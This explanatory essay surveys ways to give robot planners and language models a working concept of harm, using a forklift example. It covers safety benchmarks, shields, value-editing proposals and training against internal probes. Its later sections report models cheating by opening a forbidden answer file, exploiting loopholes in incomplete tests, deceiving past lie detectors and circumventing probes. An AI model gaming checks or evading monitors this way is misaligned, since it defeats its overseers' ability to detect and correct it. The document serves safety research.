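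A supporter of formal guarantees can answer that a useful specification doesn't have to define harm. The rule "No forklift enters an aisle that may contain a person" can be stated using only positions. It would keep forklifts away from Ana in aisle 7, but it wouldn't protect her from a leaking drum or a rack that a forklift cracked last year. Extending the rule to cover every injury would again require choosing a default and a measure of welfare, on which philosophers disagree.

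A third approach is to state general rules in ordinary language and have a model interpret them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares specific rules in written constitutions for robots with universal ones such as Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. The effect of such a universal rule depends on what the model classifies as an injury and as a human being, and no verifier can currently prove those classifications correct. A narrow specification covers fewer harms, but it offers a stronger guarantee against them.

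### Tests on robots

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure these judgements. Sermanet and colleagues built the first, which contains 500,000 situations and three million instructions, based partly on hospital injury reports. They ask a model, with or without giving it a constitution, whether an instruction is desirable in its context, and compare its answer with people's answers.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with constraints on a robot. They tested models from September 2025.

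| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely type of injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Say how an action changes the possibility of injury | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Identify the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
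| Point only to objects that satisfy the robot's constraints | 38.6% to 75% of responses broke a constraint |

The second task is the closest to evaluating Harms(action, person), and models did much worse on it than on naming the injury. A model that always answered that the action makes no difference would score 38%. The scenarios include unusual dangers by design, so the error rates would be lower on routine deliveries. Training one of Google's robotics models on only 200 examples with written reasoning reduced its constraint violations below those of every major model tested.

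Current models still cause harm when they control robots. Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. In one task, the robot has to put a cup on a coaster with a laptop in between. In another, a cat jumps into a basket when the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. In a third, the robot is told to move a hot pan onto a wooden board and then put it in the user's hands. Harm includes dangerous conduct that injures nobody, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand.

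Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, had harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%. The lowest and highest rates probably come from different settings. 9.06% equals 25 out of 276, which would be three runs of each simulated task, and 76.92% equals 10 out of 13.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, LEASH, resembles a shield whose predicate is a learned judgement. A separate model receives the camera images and a written safety policy, and scores the safety of the task, each proposed action and critical operations such as opening the gripper. The robot proceeds only if the score exceeds a threshold. LEASH lowered the harm rate of all six models, and four of them caused no harm on the physical robot. The physical result is weak evidence of safety because there were so few tasks. Even a robot that causes harm in 20% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 13 independent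 runs without causing any.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and passes them to other models to carry out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes when the area is clear. It identified the moment of a key event in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A forklift moving at two metres per second would travel almost two metres in that time. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether such a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

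Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses, including transportation and any work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That prohibition would cover driving a forklift past Ana.

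## How a planner's values can be attached to concepts

A shield blocks a harmful action after the agent has proposed it. A designer can instead make harm part of the score the planner optimises, so that it searches for safe plans from the start. This requires linking a concept in the world model to the planner's preferences. In a planner with separate modules, engineers can write that link into the score.

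### A harm term in the score

A planner with a learned model usually scores a plan by adding up the predicted rewards and the value of the last predicted state. Let $m(z)$ be a harm readout, such as a linear probe that turns a latent state $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. The designer can subtract this number at every predicted state, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{score}_\lambda = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} \big(r(z_k, a_k) - \lambda\, m(z_{k+1})\big) + V(z_{t+H})\right].$$

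The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the forklift's planner looks three steps ahead, each step lasts 10 seconds, and a plan loses one point per second. Every plan loses 30 points within the horizon, and the final value is minus the number of seconds still to go. Aisle 7 takes 40 seconds and the detour takes 70. A third plan is to wait in the depot for 30 seconds and then take the detour. The readout gives 0.002, 0.030 and 0.010 for the three predicted states in aisle 7. Nobody is at risk on the detour, but the readout still gives 0.004 for each state there because of slight interference from other concepts.

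| Plan | Rewards | Final value | Sum of readouts | Score, $\lambda = 500$ | Score, $\lambda = 2{,}000$ | Score, $\lambda = 20{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 7 | −30 | −10 | 0.042 | −61 | −124 | −880 |
| Detour | −30 | −40 | 0.012 | −76 | −94 | −310 |
| Wait, then detour | −30 | −70 | 0.009 | −104.5 | −118 | −280 |

The planner chooses the detour over aisle 7 when $\lambda$ exceeds $30/(0.042-0.012) = 1{,}000$, and waiting over the detour when $\lambda$ exceeds $30/(0.012-0.009) = 10{,}000$. Above that second weight the forklift stays in the depot, and because the planner faces the same choice each time it replans, the forklift never leaves. The weight therefore has to be between 1,000 and 10,000 for the forklift to take the detour, and this range depends on how noisy the readout is. If the noise on the detour rose to 0.014 per state, the two routes would have the same sum,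 and no weight would make the planner choose the detour over aisle 7.

The harm term covers only the states within the horizon. If the forklift would reach the worker in the fourth step, the readout adds no penalty, and a value function trained only on delivery time won't account for the harm either. The designer can train a second value function, $V_m$, to estimate the sum of all later readouts, and replace the final value $V$ with $V - \lambda V_m$. The readout also has to be accurate on the states that the world model predicts. A probe trained on encodings of real camera images may not be, so the designer has to test it on both.

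Several existing systems plan in this way, without the harm term. TD-MPC, a robot-control algorithm that Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2022, ranks sampled action sequences by their predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state, with later rewards counting for less. MuZero searches a tree of moves and combines the same two quantities along each branch. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) lists other systems that use an explicit model to choose actions, including Value Prediction Networks, MCTSNet and Thinker.

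Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an architecture built around a cost module. The module combines an intrinsic cost, which engineers set and training never changes, with a trainable critic, which predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow from a state. The system plans by searching for actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun has since proposed adding guardrail objectives, fixed safety costs that the system must minimise along with the cost of its task.

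This kind of planner applies its guardrails to every plan it considers, whereas a language model can disregard a sentence in its prompt. But a guardrail still depends on its input. Engineers can hard-code a limit on motor force because a sensor reports the force, while a cost for injuring people has to take its input from the learned model. If further training changes how the model represents injury, the cost will measure something else, even though its formula is the same. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, argued in 2023 that LeCun's proposal leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved.

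### Giving value to a learned concept

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes (2023) proposes a way to attach value to concepts in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as the brain does. One part of this AGI would learn a world model and produce thoughts, including plans, and another part would assign each thought a value. Byrnes calls his plan the least bad one he knows, and he has no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it would fail.

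He starts with an analogy. Someone hears the person she most admires declare that the moon is wonderful, and comes to love it too. She may then collect moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a mission there and oppose anyone who tries to blow it up, although nobody taught her these preferences one by one. In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

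$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i \omega_i v_i.$$

If "moon" has a value of 10 and "poster on a wall" has a value of 0, and each gets half the weight, the thought of a moon poster has a value of 5.

For the AGI, the plan has four steps:

1. Train the system until it has learned the concept "human flourishing", which it needs in order to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Find the activations for that concept, for example by showing the system videos and recording what is active when someone says the words.
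3. Use interpretability to check that these activations represent flourishing rather than a person saying "human flourishing" in a video.
4. Edit the value function so that these activations have a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

The averaging formula has trouble with negative values. If a designer gave "injury" a value of −10, a plan to fetch first aid would score badly because it includes that concept. Byrnes tentatively suggests that a thought in which something is first present and then absent gets the opposite sign, which would explain why someone who loves the moon dislikes the thought of it exploding. The same rule would make first aid attractive. But the average would still ignore who harms whom, unless the weights or the concepts depended on each person's role.

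The plan also works only for some concepts. Byrnes thinks the target has to be a single unit in the world model, so he rejects complicated ones such as the total utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. By that standard, "injury" or "pain" is a better target than harm in the causal sense, which is a poor one because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. He also rejects "I am being helpful". To find the activations for it, designers would have to identify times when the system was sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was sincere or pretending.

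Byrnes warns that an agent that values only flourishing may neglect to recharge its batteries. A perfect planner would work out that charging serves its goal, but a real one probably has to value useful habits directly. He would therefore let the old values decay slowly while the learning algorithm gives new value to whatever promotes flourishing. The code would then not distinguish ends from means, so on reflection the agent might decide to pursue the means. Byrnes hopes flourishing would keep the highest value, because he expects the algorithm to give a means less value than its end.

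The edit to the agent's values is also difficult to time, because the designers have to make it after the agent has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. Later, as the agent learns more or considers unfamiliar plans, the associations that make up "human flourishing" may begin to conflict. The agent would then decide for itself what it cares about, and Byrnes says the designers would have no control over the result.

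The agent might also deceive itself about how much flourishing there is. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to her ceiling. She would judge that plan by her current values, and it would score badly. A commenter objects that people often accept substitutes for what they value. Some bodybuilders use synthol to imitate muscle, and people who value harmony often just avoid conflict. Once people value the substitute, they resist correction because it looks like a loss. Byrnes replies that this objection combines three different failures.

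The commenter's point makes the first edit more important. An agent that judges plans by its current values will protect those values just as firmly if the designers mistakenly attached them to "the camera shows an injury" instead of to injury itself.

Byrnes wrote the plan for systems with a world model and a value function. In 2023 he guessed that language models would reach their limits before becoming dangerous, but said the plan could become relevant to agents that combine them with a lot of reinforcement learning. Developers have since built many such agents, but a language model has no separate value function to edit.

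### Byrnes's later views

By 2026 Byrnes had turned to a different approach. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the reward function by far the most important place to intervene. The 2023 plan belongs to the other broad approach, in which designers choose a specific goal and build the AGI to pursue it. He is now much more pessimistic about that approach.

In Byrnes's proposal, the AGI would watch many videos of people and form concepts for their emotions. Programmers would then find and label those concepts so that the reward could depend on them. One part of the reward, Sympathy Reward, is positive when the AGI thinks a friend feels pleasure and negative when it thinks a friend is suffering. Byrnes expects that a powerful AGI with only this reward would ruthlessly maximise pleasure, for instance by putting everyone on heroin drips. He would therefore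 add an Approval Reward, which depends on what people feel when they think about the AGI. He argues that in humans this reward produces pride in being honest and helpful.

Sympathy also depends on whom the AGI counts as a person. Byrnes worries that it might be indifferent to some people, or might care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them. His proposed detectors respond to faces and human speech, so they would not respond to a silent worker hidden behind a stack of pallets. The AGI would have to extend its sympathy to people it infers are there but cannot see or hear.

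He hasn't decided whether the labels should keep updating the AGI's values indefinitely or stop at some point. Both options seem unacceptable to him, though he leans towards continuing the updates. He expects even the plan he currently favours to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Retargeting a learned search

Byrnes's 2023 plan needs a value function that designers can find. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, considers a trained system that nobody divided into modules. He assumes that the system has concepts similar to ours (the natural abstraction hypothesis) and that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside it, which can take many different goals as input and look for ways to reach them. If both assumptions hold, researchers with very good interpretability tools would find the search process and the concept they want,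 then set the search's goal to that concept. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

If the method worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. The designers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that researchers would have to write the target in the system's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and that they would have to reset the goal repeatedly during training. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He argues that if either assumption is false, many rival proposals would fail too, and that a system without a general search process might not be very dangerous.

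Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts the second assumption because he considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the work is deciding which plans to generate. Suppose a forklift agent generates ten routes from habits it learned when it was rewarded only for speed, and all ten go through occupied aisles. Retargeting its final choice would make it take the least dangerous of the ten, but wouldn't make it generate a plan that starts with calling Ana out of aisle 7.

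Wentworth replies that a search need not try every option. A* search uses an estimate of the remaining cost, and a program can generate that estimate by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit as the estimate. From $(0,0)$, this is 5 for an exit at $(3,4)$ and 10 for an exit at $(6,8)$. The formula depends on the maze's geometry but works for any exit. He expects trained systems to contain many such general shortcuts.

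Shah then distinguishes two kinds of system. In one, the whole system is a search for a single goal, and he sees no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. In the other, the search is a subroutine and a different part of the system chooses its subgoals, so aligning the system would mean aligning that part. Wentworth has the second kind in mind, with a search that calls itself on smaller problems, and he would change the goal of only the outermost call. Shah accepts that a trained system could have this structure and sees no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expects real systems to be more specialised.

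Wentworth and Shah also disagree about whether researchers could retarget a human brain. Wentworth argues that human brains must contain a search that accepts new goals, because an employee can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice one week and ship books abroad the next. He thinks researchers with complete access to a brain could retarget this search, although the result would be quite unlike a normal person. Shah expects that they couldn't.

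One commenter fears that retargeted systems would lose out to specialised ones, and gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. Much of Stockfish's speed comes from shortcuts for judging who will win. Someone who retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible could no longer rely on those shortcuts or on its endgame tables. Another commenter replies that competition may not be that fierce, and that a system able to handle many new tasks must have abilities that work for many goals. General problem-solving abilities may carry over to new goals, but avoiding injuries could still require shortcuts that a system trained on deliveries never learned.

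Shah also objects that retargeting needs nearly complete interpretability, while some rival methods can work with a partial understanding of the network. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that its opponent's activations represent making a pathogen, even if nobody understood the rest of the network. One commenter suggests a less demanding use for Wentworth's idea, in which researchers who could read a search's goal but not edit it would retrain the system until the goal was right.

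### Evidence from a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to search without an explicit world model. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

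Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent plans with two concepts for each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes that read only one square's 32 numbers predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board itself. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

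These paths changed as the agent computed. Several grew at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. Bush and colleagues gave the agent 15 extra rounds of computation by making it stand still for five steps, and the decoded plans then predicted its later actions more accurately. The concepts could first be decoded at about the point in training when extra time to compute began to help the agent solve more puzzles. In some examples, the agent appeared to drop a blocked route and form a longer one. Such examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates plans, so that evidence is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

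Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plans to show that they cause its moves. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added a probe's vector for "never" to the numbers for chosen squares on the short route, and a direction vector to those at the start of the long route. The agent then solved the puzzle by walking the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

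An engineer could use the same method on a forklift agent by adding "never" to the squares of aisle 7. This would change the agent's plan but not its goal. In the edited puzzles, the agent still put every box on a target, and the study didn't identify a place that stores the goal. The results partly support both sides. Training produced a real search, as Wentworth's proposal requires, but the two concepts it uses are about steps and boxes, which fits Shah's expectation that such searches are specialised. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

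Xu and colleagues found neurons in language models that encode an expectation of success, which is evidence of learned values. Byrnes's kind of edit would also require someone to connect a chosen concept to those neurons and show that the model then pursues that concept.

### A readout used as a reward

A designer who can't find the place where a network stores its values can still use a readout to train them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues did this to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on a dataset of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, in four stages:

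1. The model writes an answer. One probe marks the passages that make checkable claims, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it in a separate context.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is the relevant score multiplied by ratings of how readable and how relevant the response is, so a response that is off the topic earns little even if the probe approves of it.
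4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more reward.

The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check the original claims. Once trained, they cost about 1/90 as much to run per rewarded response as the Gemini grader. They were also well calibrated, so when a probe gave a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model therefore can't raise its reward by changing how it represents a false claim internally. It has to change what it writes, although it could still learn to write text that the probes misclassify.

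The complete system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model, and its results on standard benchmarks held up. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Inserting retractions and corrections into an answer prevents further false claims | 35 |
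| Retractions and corrections resolve the claims they address | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction therefore depends on probes that run while the model is answering. When corrections were not inserted into the answer, the reduction was 31%. The original model achieved about the same reduction with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. Training on the readout added a good deal to the full system but did less to change what the model writes without inserted corrections.

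The 58% figure also relies on best-of-32 sampling, in which the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim and the system keeps the one with the best score. This is a very simple planner whose score comes from a concept readout. The system was slightly less effective with a single response.

A designer could train a forklift agent the same way, with a harm probe on a frozen world model as part of the reward. Getting the labels would be the hard part. Gemini could check many factual claims by searching the web, but no search can show whether a route the forklift never took would have injured Ana.

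## What optimisation does to a concept readout

A harm readout that is accurate on test data can fail once a system optimises against it. A planner that compares many plans tends to choose one that the readout wrongly rates as safe. Training a network to lower the readout can also make it fail, because training can change the activations that the readout takes as input.

### Searching through a readout's mistakes

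Suppose a forklift's planner generates 1,000 routes. Half are detours that take 70 seconds and harm nobody. The other half are shortcuts that take 40 seconds and would each injure someone. The planner loses one point per second, plus 10,000 points if the harm readout flags the route. The readout never flags a safe route, and it has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful one.

On average, the readout flags 495 of the 500 shortcuts and misses five. The flagged shortcuts score −10,040, the detours −70 and the missed shortcuts −40, so the planner takes a missed shortcut. Only about 1% of the unflagged routes are harmful, but the planner picks a harmful one unless the readout flags all 500 shortcuts. The probability of that is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it doesn't apply to the missed shortcuts.

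With $n$ harmful shortcuts, the probability that the planner chooses one is $1 - 0.99^n$. This is 1% for one shortcut and 10% for ten, so the same readout becomes less safe as the search finds more shortcuts. If a second readout had independent errors, both would miss only one shortcut in 10,000, and the probability for 500 shortcuts would fall from 99% to 5%. But two probes that read the same activations are likely to share many of their mistakes.

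The result also depends on how much the errors vary between plans. Suppose the readout fails only when pallets hide the worker, which happens on 1% of deliveries. It then misses every shortcut on those deliveries and none on the others, so the planner chooses a harmful route 1% of the time instead of 99%.

Selection also affects readouts that give a graded estimate of harm. If all the plans are equally good, the planner picks the one whose harm the readout underestimates most. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that underestimate averages 1.5 standard deviations with ten plans and 3.2 with 1,000.

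In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report a gap of this kind in language models. They used lie detectors to choose which answers costly human reviewers should check during training. Even with a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for models with one billion parameters and 14% for models with 405 billion. Training that rewards whatever gets past the detector would tend to produce such deception.

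A readout can also do well on test data yet give an optimiser almost no guidance. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes training a model to write tasks, with a probe's estimate as the main reward. Some probes classified unseen examples well but gave nearly the same reward to every task the current model wrote, so the model had little to learn from. The designer of a harm readout should therefore test it on plans that the planner generates.

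### Expressing a concept and relying on it

In these examples the readout and the network stay fixed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies what happens when training changes the network.

A model expresses a concept to the extent that its activations or outputs contain it. It relies on the concept to the extent that its output would change if the concept did. A program that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but the score it gives shouldn't depend on gender. A chatbot has to rely on the concept of harm to refuse a harmful request, but its answer should contain nothing harmful.

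The forklift's designer wants the value function to rely heavily on predicted injury so that it chooses plans without injuries. Penalising every activation that represents injury could defeat this purpose, because the network could lower the penalty by no longer predicting injuries.

To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues split a network at one layer. Let $z$ be the activation there, $s(z)$ the score that the later layers compute from it, and $v$ a concept direction of length 1. One measure is the gradient $\nabla s(z) \cdot v$, the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along $v$. Another multiplies this by the amount of the concept present:

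$$\nu = \big(\nabla s(z) \cdot v\big)\,\big(z \cdot v\big).$$

The training loss includes the average of the squared measure, with a weight $\lambda$. Suppose $s(z) = 2z_1 + 0.5z_2$, the concept direction is $(0, 1)$ and the activation is $(1, 3)$. The gradient measure is 0.5, and its product with the activation's component along the concept direction is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Training can bring this product to zero by changing the coefficient 0.5 to zero, so that the score ignores the concept. It can also change the activation to $(1, 0)$, so that the layer no longer encodes the concept.

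One test used chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain. A classifier trained on them learned to rely on the drain, and its accuracy was 33.3% in the group where it did worst. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%. Penalising reliance on drains while still training on the unbalanced X-rays closed most of this gap, and some versions closed it completely. The researchers had estimated the directions to penalise from 600 X-rays balanced for drains and collapsed lungs.

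Another test concerned sycophancy, here a chatbot's tendency to change its answer when a user disputes it. A round of preference training made the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples barely helped. Penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy at about its earlier level, and the model still gained the same abilities. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

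### Changing the behaviour or changing the readout

A designer who wants to reduce what a model expresses can penalise a readout of the text it writes. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes text $y$, and $q(y)$ the harm readout for that text. The average readout is $C = \sum_y \pi(y)\,q(y)$. If $q$ comes from the model's own activations, training changes both factors, and the product rule gives

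$$\nabla C = \sum_y q(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla q(y).$$

The term with $\nabla \pi$ changes how often the model writes each text, and the term with $\nabla q$ changes the readout a given text produces.

Suppose a model writes a harmful plan with probability 0.4 and a safe one with probability 0.6, and their harm readouts are 0.9 and 0.1. The average readout is $0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42$. If the model writes the harmful plan half as often, the average falls to $0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26$. If the model instead behaves as before but its activations change so that the harmful plan's readout is 0.5, the average also falls to $0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26$.

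When gradients flow through the readout, training optimises both the text the model produces and the activations the readout uses. When designers use the readout only as a score, training directly optimises only the text. The activations can still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both. Designers can keep this from affecting the score by taking the readout from a frozen copy of the model, as in the hallucination experiment in *Features as Rewards*.

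### Drift, erasure and nonlinear encoding

A model trained against a probe may still use a concept that the probe no longer detects. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention, a term they chose because it doesn't suggest that the model intends to hide anything. They cite earlier work on it, including a 2026 study by Taufeeque and co-authors that used deception probes in reinforcement learning.

The paper's clearest evidence comes from DINOv2, an image network trained to distinguish land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training images appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the network could predict the label from the background alone. Accuracy in the worst group was 51.6% after ordinary training, and between 93% and 97.7% when training penalised reliance on the background at the last layer. The background representation changed in one of three ways, depending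 on the method.

When the penalty always acted on the original background direction, the network learned to encode the background along a different one. As long as information about the background would reduce errors on the task, gradient descent pushes the layers below the penalty to encode it in directions the penalty doesn't affect. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps kept up with this change, and accuracy in the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

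Information about the background could also disappear from the layer. This happened with the penalty that multiplies the gradient by the amount of the concept present, which the network can reduce by no longer encoding the background. Even a new nonlinear probe then failed to detect the background. The penalty on the gradient alone left it readable.

Finally, the concept could persist in a form that no linear probe can read. This happened with LEACE, a method that edited one layer's activations so that images with land backgrounds had the same average activation as images with water backgrounds. At that layer, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

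For example, suppose a network's activation is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ when a person is present, and $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ when nobody is. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means is zero, and no linear readout can separate them. The product of the two numbers is 1 when a person is present and −1 otherwise, so later layers that compute this product can still use the information.

Recomputing a direction more often doesn't always prevent circumvention. Fel and colleagues repeatedly located an unwanted feature in a small simulated network and removed its direction. With 20 or more training steps between removals, the network rebuilt the feature in linear form. With ten or fewer, it relied on a nonlinear form instead. After another removal, its accuracy was still 80%, though it could have reached at most 65% without the feature. They ran this simulation only once per setting.

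Whether a concept remains "monitorable" therefore depends on which monitor someone uses. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | Monitor after training | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | A concept that this probe can still read |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | A concept that has drifted |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | A concept that persists in nonlinear form |
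| 4 | A probe on a different layer | A concept that another layer encodes more readably |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | A concept in the text or image, whether or not the trained model represents it |

Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, which a warehouse operator may not have for injuries that no camera shows.

### An experiment on cheating

Fel and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen3.5-9B, using a number puzzle at which it could cheat. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Its prompt included a range containing the target and an instruction not to open a file where the target was written. The model could earn the full reward by opening the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

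Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Subtracting a readout of cheating from the reward nearly eliminated cheating and brought honest solutions to 96–98%, whether gradients flowed through the readout, the readout was used only as a score, or the score came from a separate frozen model. Discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs.

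When gradients flowed through the readout, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates, where guessing would give 0.5. With the other methods, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

The change in behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, which were not part of the training. The untrained model opened this file in 30% of episodes. After ordinary training on the number puzzle, the model opened it in 99% of episodes, and after training with a cheating readout, it opened it in at most 0.4%.

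Results for a forklift may be worse than these. In the number puzzle, a model could earn the full reward without cheating. But for a forklift, a safe route that takes 30 seconds longer always earns less, so training would keep pushing the model to get past the readout throughout.

### An experiment on harmful answers

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models by backpropagating through probes, which supplied the only alignment signal. They found that they could improve a model's behaviour by updating the probes continuously, and that the target property remained linearly decodable.

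Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness part of this work on Mistral 7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. They compared it with a reward based on a difference-of-means direction in a frozen copy of the initial model. Harmfulness below is scored from 0 to 1 on answers to harmful requests. The safe requests come from a test for excessive refusal.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
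|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Gradients through updated probes | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Score from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama | Gradients through updated probes | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Score from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The frozen copy produced the least harmful answers and preserved the original probe, but the models refused more safe requests. The two methods also use different kinds of direction, so Fel and colleagues ran a control in which the same probe supplied only a score. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86, which suggests that the gradients caused the damage.

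In both studies, a new linear probe could still read harmfulness, reaching 0.84–0.86 after 50 updates. Updating the probe also helped in both. At the strength Libon and colleagues used, training through a fixed probe left harmfulness at 0.53–0.62, while updating the probe brought it down to 0.05–0.07. But the models trained with updated probes answered only 36–52% of the safe requests.

After 400 updates on Mistral with gradients flowing through the readout, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A planner that subtracted such a readout would tend to favour harm. However, a change in direction alone is a poor sign that the probe has failed. With the frozen copy, Mistral's harmfulness direction rotated by about 50 degrees, and the original probe still worked.

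Even with a frozen copy, the model can learn to write text that exploits the readout's mistakes. In longer runs, answers to harmful requests turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusals, which scored as harmless. The original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85, but the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe requests. As in the forklift's search through 1,000 routes, optimisation found outputs that scored well on the readout but that nobody wanted. Most of the harmfulness results come from a single run per setting.

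### Representing the gap between the reward and the goal

A model trained on a flawed reward may learn to represent the flaw. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A complete set measured whether the programs worked. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and no more than about 0.1 on the complete ones.

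Throughout training, they asked the model about a fixed set of solutions: whether each one was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Other language models graded the answers. The researchers also made difference-of-means directions for the three abilities from the activations just before the model answered. On new examples, these had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Each ability appeared at about the following training step:

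| Ability | In the activations | In the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution could pass | 96 | 103 |

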